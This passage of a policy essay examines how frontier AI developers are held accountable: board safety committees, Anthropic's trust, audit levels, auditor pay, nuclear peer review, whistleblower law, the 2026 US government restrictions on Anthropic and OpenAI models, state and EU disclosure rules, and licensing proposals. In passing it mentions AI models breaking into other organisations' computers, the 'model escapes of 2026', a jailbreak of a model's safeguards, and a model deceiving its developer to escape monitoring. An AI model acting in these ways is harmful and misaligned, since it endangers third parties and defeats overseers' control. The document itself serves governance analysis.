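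On paper this is much stronger than the accord's fourth layer, because the committee can refuse a release. It is unclear whether it ever has. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. At the time of the restructuring, most members also sat on the company's board, so they were reviewing launches that they were also responsible for making profitable. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee has reviewed, delayed and refused without revealing anything about the models.

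### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic gave people who own none of its shares the power to choose some of its directors, through a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the company described the Trust in 2023, the trustees could choose one of five directors, and were to gain the right to choose a majority over the following years. The idea is that directors chosen by the Trust will be freer to put safety before profit.

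Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a particular launch, because a trustee who objects to an imminent release can only try to persuade the directors or replace them later. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that outsiders could not judge the Trust's strength because Anthropic had not published the size of that majority.

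The 2026 changes to Anthropic's policy brought the trustees closer to individual decisions. The most useful change may be their power to request outside reviews, because trustees who hear only from executives have little basis for disagreeing with them. This power works best if the trustees choose the reviewer and the questions themselves, and receive the review before executives can edit it.

Courts can also make directors pay attention. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell, an American manufacturer, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019 because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are also incorporated in Delaware. A safety committee gives their directors a defence against such a claim, but its minutes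 also show what they knew. Shareholders win these cases only when a board has almost completely neglected its duty, so courts will rarely punish directors who received a warning, discussed it and made the wrong choice.

### How much an audit can assure

Companies use the word "audit" for anything from a week of testing to years of inspection. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and many co-authors proposed a common scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's results.

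At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and trust much of what the company tells them. At higher levels, they see more confidential material, examine the whole organisation as well as its models, and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, they would continuously verify the company's claims with methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. Governments might need that much assurance for a treaty between rivals. Brundage and his co-authors regard AAL-1 as roughly the best practice of early 2026 and AAL-2 as a realistic near-term goal for the leading developers.

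METR's reviews of Anthropic belong near the bottom of this scale because METR assumed that many of the company's answers were honest. Embedded evaluators should be able to reach a higher level. A company could hire an auditor at any level under the accord. Requiring each report to state its level would stop a firm from presenting a brief inspection as a thorough one.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, explain their methods and state what they left out. She also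 doubts the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls it reviews.

### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client for future fees has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron, whose books Andersen had approved, collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002, the US Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the firms they audit. It also moved the power to hire and pay the auditor from management to independent directors, and set up a board to inspect auditors.

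Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested reforms of this kind in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules. They chose these factories' auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

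Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers randomised the change, so the result is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of banks. But they changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund rather than the repeat measurements. Audits of models are also harder to check than measurements of chimney smoke, which an engineer can repeat, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

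AI companies could adopt most of this design without a new law. The six signatories could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue. An independent body could use the fund to pay auditors, assign them to companies, and have a second team repeat part of each audit. Random assignment might be impractical at first because so few auditors are qualified, but the body could at least rotate them between companies.

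### How nuclear operators policed one another

The companies also agreed in the accord to meet regularly and set standards. The American nuclear industry has shown that companies can police one another, though under unusual conditions. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down every plant.

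About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff borrowed from other utilities. The team watches people at work for a couple of weeks and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but it reveals them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know that its failings endanger their own businesses.

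Operators faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer made INPO membership a condition of cover and considered the grades when it set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed up both pressures with its power to shut a plant.

Changing the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania took pressure from both the industry and the regulator. INPO, the industry's own body, criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the regulator, the NRC, closed the plant after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then wrote to the directors of the utility that owned the plant, condemning the management so severely that the company's two top executives soon left.

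Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s and 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies were less suited to one because they competed and guarded their technology. In INPO's early years, most utilities were regional monopolies, so they could share everything they learned. AI companies are more like oil companies. Anthropic deleted much of METR's November assessment to avoid helping rivals, and it would be very unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers spend two weeks in its offices. An AI institute would need its own inspectors, with strict limits on what they could share.

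It would also need a sanction. An AI company that got the worst grade would not lose its insurance or its right to operate, so its competitors' disapproval would do it little harm. The large cloud providers could provide part of that sanction by refusing to run models from a developer that failed inspection, though several of them own AI developers or large stakes in them. They might also break competition law if they acted together without the government's permission.

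### Staff who report problems

Employees can see risks that a company doesn't show its auditors. Basu cites a New York Times report that people inside OpenAI warned about safety some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers, and that executives dismissed the warnings. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had noticed the danger, but the company lacked a way to make its executives respond.

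In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. They found that companies whose employees made more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines in later years. Their earlier results, described in Harvard Business Review in 2018, drew on 1.2 million reports at 936 listed companies. In those results, an increase of one standard deviation in the use of the system, a fairly large but not extreme difference between firms, went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

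A company that listens to its staff may also treat its customers well, so the hotline may not have caused the difference. Even so, the finding means that directors who see only two reports a year can't assume all is well, because their staff may not know about the hotline or may not trust it. A board should therefore worry about a sudden fall in reports at least as much as about a rise.

An employee who gets no answer inside the company may want to warn a regulator or the public, but AI companies have sometimes made speaking out expensive. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. They were also forbidden to mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later disclosed the Bing test in India, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he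 was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and OpenAI released former employees from it.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate public warnings if the other channels failed.

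California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. This protection applies even if the company has broken no other law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to their directors, which makes it harder for executives to ignore a warning quietly.

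The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds falsified test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts, and contractors have even less protection. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it too covers only breaches of the law.

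Employers worry that broad protection would let disgruntled staff leak trade secrets, or let people who lose an argument about safety take it to the press. Sending reports to a regulator bound by confidentiality addresses most of these concerns, but the regulator needs staff who can understand the reports.

### The governance grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades but did not publish the individual ones.

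Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai failed. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so the grades measure how a company treats its critics more than whether its board can stop a launch. The reviewers judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In 2025, Meta had gone to arbitration to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her critical memoir.

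In the index, the Future of Life Institute also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who has the authority to decide.

Governance was Anthropic's second-best category, but the reviewers still criticised the company for retreating from its pledge to pause. An advocacy group chose the indicators and the panel, and a different panel might have weighted the indicators differently. However, the top three companies rank in the same order in SaferAI's governance scores, which used a different method and earlier documents. The evidence predates the accord, and the Future of Life Institute had published no newer edition by the start of December 2026. The next edition could show whether xAI, which received a failing grade in July and signed the accord in September, has built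 any of the four layers.

### Whether customers reward answerable companies

Accountability takes time, but its supporters argue that it can speed up deployment overall. Basu reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned." A hospital manager who buys an AI system, for example, has to justify the choice to doctors, lawyers and an insurer, and an independent report gives the manager something to show them. Brundage and his co-authors make this argument for audits, and Desai says that details such as who performed an assessment and what it excluded shape executives' choice of supplier.

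Suppose fifty banks would each spend five months checking a new model before using it. An audit delays the launch by six weeks but shortens each bank's check to two months. The banks can then start using the model after three and a half months instead of five, and they avoid doing the same work fifty times. But a member of the public who would have used the model on the first day waits six weeks longer. The argument that audits speed up adoption therefore works best for business customers in regulated industries.

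Older forms of certification provide some evidence for this. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Well-run companies may have been more likely to seek certification, though the matching should have removed some of that difference. Injury rates fell only slightly among the adopters, and the total cost of injuries did not fall, so certification can help a company sell more without making it much safer.

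A certificate with lax standards can even mislead people. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites carrying a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. If an accord lets companies choose their own auditors, the weakest developers have the same incentive to choose a lenient one.

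Customers also focus on risks to themselves. A bank will ask whether a model leaks account details or invents figures, because those mistakes would cost it money. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the developer's unreleased models are secure, since the harm would fall mostly on other people. Customers can therefore create a market for audits of reliability and data protection, but a board or a regulator will have to insist on audits of catastrophic risk.

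## Review by governments before release

A government can make companies deal with risks that their customers have little reason to ask about. It has four main ways to do so, and they differ most in what happens if officials do nothing.

| Form of review | Example | If officials do nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | New medicines | The product stays off the market | People wait for useful products |
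| Certification partly delegated to the maker | New types of aircraft | The product stays off the market | The maker's own employees do much of the checking |
| Notice and disclosure | New ingredients in American food supplements | The product goes on sale | Officials may learn of a danger and be unable to stop it |
| Emergency order | Grounding a type of aircraft | The product stays in use | It comes late and often in a hurry |

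Delegation lets an agency handle more designs than its own staff could check, though it drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. No American or European law yet requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Legislators have relied mainly on disclosure, while the White House has used an emergency order and informal requests. Most proposals for stricter rules borrow from aircraft or drug regulation.

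### How the United States came to license drugs

A 1938 American law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, where many pregnant women took it for nausea. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier, found the evidence inadequate. Each time she asked for more, the 60 days began again.

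Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, was still refusing to approve thalidomide in November 1961, when its German manufacturer withdrew it because doctors had linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide. At least 17 of them were American, even though the drug had not been approved in the United States, because US law barely regulated trials. Richardson-Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors to try on patients, many of whom did not know the drug was experimental.

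In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug and patients' informed consent before testing one on them. It also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but the requirement to prove effectiveness makes trials so long, and it prompted most of the economists' complaints about delay.

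### What each trial phase decides

A company must notify the FDA 30 days before it first tests a drug on people, and may go ahead if the agency does not object. The FDA therefore allows tests on a few dozen volunteers by default, but requires explicit approval before the company sells the drug, which could expose millions of patients to the risk. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, calculated the average durations and success rates below for 2011 to 2020.

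| Stage | People | Main question | Average time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | What dose can people tolerate? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work reliably, and what are its less common side effects? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| FDA review | No new patients | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 91% |

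Multiplying the four rates shows that about 8% of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. The FDA approves most of the applications it receives because companies have already dropped the weak drugs. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate, and it comes before companies pay for the largest trial.

The agency's own review takes only about an eighth of the ten and a half years. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, puts the typical total at seven to eight years and attributes that length partly to regulators' assumption that drug candidates often don't work. BIO's figures support this assumption, but it may stop being true if AI designs better drugs, as Amodei expects.

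Even a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000, so companies must keep reporting harm after approval.

The FDA has faster routes for urgent needs. Under priority review, it aims to decide in six months instead of ten. Since 1992 it has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises to confirm the benefit later. This can leave an ineffective drug on sale for years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 but stayed on the market until 2023.

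In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Pfizer applied for its Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020 with results from a trial of about 44,000 people, and the FDA authorised it three weeks later. The FDA had also authorised hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 that March, on much weaker evidence, and revoked the authorisation in June. A regulator can accept weaker evidence more safely if the permission is temporary and easy to revoke, and the same would apply to a hosted AI model.

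### The voluntary order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", so a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology would not qualify.

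Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", so officials may see it well before the public launch. Officials can also help choose those partners. Early access is valuable to companies because it can help them fix flaws in their software before attackers find them.

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The legal forum Just Security points out that doing so lawfully would have required an existing or new statute from Congress, and expects that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt without one.

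### The export-control directive

Ten days later, and three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers now need to consider whether they can identify their users' nationality.

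The government did not explain its concern in the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that every model has such narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all companies would halt nearly all new releases. This is the account of the company that received the order. The government may have had evidence it did not share, but it has published nothing to compare with Anthropic's account.

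Federal officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank Third Way, another company then found the jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in those tests. A part of the government that had not examined the model then stopped it because of the tip.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to submit future frontier models for federal testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when officials and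 the company disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sexton complains that the administration never explained what had changed to make the models safe.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied with a limited release on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that the model's strongest version was below its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It also objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. The administration consented on 8 July, and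 OpenAI released the model widely the next day, 13 days after the limited release began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restraint voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress doubts that "voluntary" means much when OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that report is right, every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses such a request.

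### Licensing without published criteria

Critics from different political camps have called the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing because officials act arbitrarily and after the fact.

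The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders still do not know which models it covers or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments, two questions Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. In September the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents. The government then declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

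A company that applies to sell a drug knows what evidence it needs and when to expect an answer. If the FDA refuses, it must give reasons that the company can challenge in court. The White House has shown that it can block a release as a licensing agency would, but it has not publicly offered AI developers evidence requirements, a timetable, or reasons they can challenge in court. The evidence that its reviews amount to a system comes mainly from two episodes in a single month, both over within three weeks. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and its stronger complaint is that nobody outside the government can tell whether it was.

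### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

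The state cannot block a release under this law, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to replace its old pledge to pause in the way it did.

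Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers might meet none of these conditions.

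New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California, and developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that it has occurred. The state will also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

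### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

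The voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the market, but the company still decides whether to launch.

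Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act by ordering a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it does not approve models before release. Such an order is an emergency measure with a legal basis and a published procedure, both of which the American directive lacked. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

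| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials require approval first? | No | No | No |
| Can they withdraw a model under this law? | No | No | Yes |
| First incident report due | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |

The European deadlines depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a security breach even if no one is hurt. The signatory must then send updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

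All these rules depend on the developer noticing an incident and classifying it honestly. After the model escapes of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called for mandatory reports, more information about internal deployment, and the power for officials to investigate serious incidents. Officials with this power could find out about an incident that the company had judged too minor to report.

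### Proposals for compulsory review

Sexton wants Congress to require an independent safety review before any frontier model is released to the public, and a ban on releasing any model that fails. Decisions would be temporary and reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure could get a model before the public does.

One option is to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, review models before release. It could easily use classified information, but the White House could interfere with its decisions. The other option is to license private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. They would be further from politics, but the companies they judged would pay them. Paying them from a central fund instead, as researchers did with factory auditors in Gujarat, would reduce that conflict of interest.

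Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included such auditors in the FRONTIER Act, a bill they introduced in July. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, even during development. The bill provides for a better emergency order, but Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before launch whether to block a model, so it would still go on sale if everyone stayed silent.

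Amodei's proposals became broader during 2026. In June he suggested compulsory outside testing above a compute threshold and a government power to block deployment. That power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. His November essay has five principles, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

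- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release through a defined process.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly an employee's access.
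- **A speed limit.** Companies would have to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by waiting before they used a much stronger model to build the next.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The extension to training and internal use is the largest change since June, because it would cover models that no customer has seen. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

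Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to the pressure to keep up with competitors. If a company finished a stronger model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about an eighth of that time, while 60 to 90 days would take up half to three-quarters. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

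A two-week trial can at least show whether a company can separate a model's permitted uses from the forbidden ones. That will be difficult, since an engineer might use the new model to repair a data pipeline that serves both safety research and the next training run. An inspector would need the company's usage logs, and lawmakers would have to define what counts as a "significantly" stronger model so that a company could not avoid the wait with a series of small upgrades.

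Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate on safety. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Capture and the shortage of experts

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large AI companies can afford lawyers and test teams that a newcomer cannot, and Amodei is asking for rules that his own company is well prepared to meet. A $5 million review would cost 1% of yearly revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 0.01% at one earning $50 billion. The existing framework already favours large companies, which had seen its secret rules while open-source developers were largely left out, according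 to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

Publishing the rules would remove that advantage. Thresholds based on compute or revenue can exempt small developers, as California's do for its heaviest duties, but they do not help a growing company about to cross them. Such a company would need advice from the agency or lower fees.

The lack of expert staff is a more immediate obstacle. CAISI's yearly budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. Congress could raise the money through fees, as it does for drug reviews. The FDA charged about $4.7 million for a new drug application with clinical data in the 2026 fiscal year, and at that price 22 model reviews would bring in more than $100 million. The reviewing agency would have to keep the fee whatever it decided, so that it gained nothing by approving a model. Even with more money, a new agency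 could not quickly hire enough people who understand frontier models, because the companies pay them very well. It would probably have to rely on licensed outside testers at first.

Sexton also warns that agencies can take years, while new models arrive every few months. The drug figures suggest that a regulator need not be so slow, because trials take up most of the time before a drug is approved. A fixed deadline for review would help, provided that missing it did not lead to automatic approval, which is what happened with drugs before 1962.

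### Foreign rivals

The risk consultancy RANE (2026) argues that American limits on release threaten to slow innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. The danger to sales is easier to see than the danger to innovation. The June directive cut off Anthropic's foreign customers without notice, and a bank in Frankfurt or Singapore might reasonably want a supplier whose service Washington cannot suspend. The 13 days of limited access to GPT-5.6 did much less damage, and OpenAI could continue its research throughout. Limits on training or internal use would harm innovation more because they would slow the research itself.

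In reply, Amodei would combine domestic rules with measures to restrain China. He would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and block China's remote use of data centres. He would also have companies guard their model weights better and stop rivals from training on the outputs of American models. If China gets around these controls, less time is available for review. A government can require the same review of foreign models sold in its market, but it cannot enforce this on weights that people download from abroad.

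### Political misuse of a veto

An administration that can withhold approval of a model can demand concessions in return for granting it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the first concessions might serve the public but later ones might limit what a model can output, a restriction the Chinese government already imposes. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a new model before an election.

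These fears have some basis. Before the June directive, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's writer suspected that the directive was part of the same feud. The government cited security, and the quick reversal fits either explanation. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, which is supposed to be independent, were now reporting informally to the White House.

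Amodei would limit the veto to listed risks and require safeguards against favouritism. The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overturn decisions. Private auditors would help less than they seem to, because under the FRONTIER Act a political appointee would still issue the order.

Such safeguards are imperfect, but rejecting a licensing law would not protect companies from a political veto. The administration used one in June without such a law, and Sexton calls a government veto the status quo. Delay is a harder problem, because a company that wins in court after six months has already lost most of a frontier model's useful life. Congress could make an emergency order lapse after, for example, 14 days unless the government had published its reasons and persuaded a judge to extend it.

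## What accident inquiries found about organisations

NASA reviewed every space shuttle launch in several stages, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX before any airline flew it. Two shuttles still broke up in flight and two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 360 people in total. In each case, some of the people involved already had evidence of the danger. Official inquiries examined why that evidence had not stopped a launch or kept an aircraft on the ground.

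### Challenger's O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle during the first two minutes of flight. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber rings, called O-rings, to keep hot gas in. On 28 January 1986 a joint on one of Challenger's boosters leaked. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died.

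The gate was the Flight Readiness Review. Thiokol certified in writing that the boosters were ready. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama, who supervised Thiokol, endorsed the certification and passed it to the shuttle programme's manager in Houston, who reported to the head of space flight at headquarters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA had followed the procedure. But it found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of review paperwork for the flight, although the rings had first been damaged in 1981. It also reconstructed how Thiokol and NASA had handled earlier signs of trouble.

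| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, a joint opened when it should have tightened | Thiokol kept the design |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Left it out of the next flight's review |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal if the first failed | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule that required one |
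| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints on one flight | Accepted that some erosion might happen again |
| January 1985 | Soot had got past rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) | Called the risk acceptable and left temperature off the chart for headquarters |
| April 1985 | Erosion in another type of joint reached 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070 | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |
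| January 1986 | They were still testing possible solutions | Staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch, in error according to their managers |

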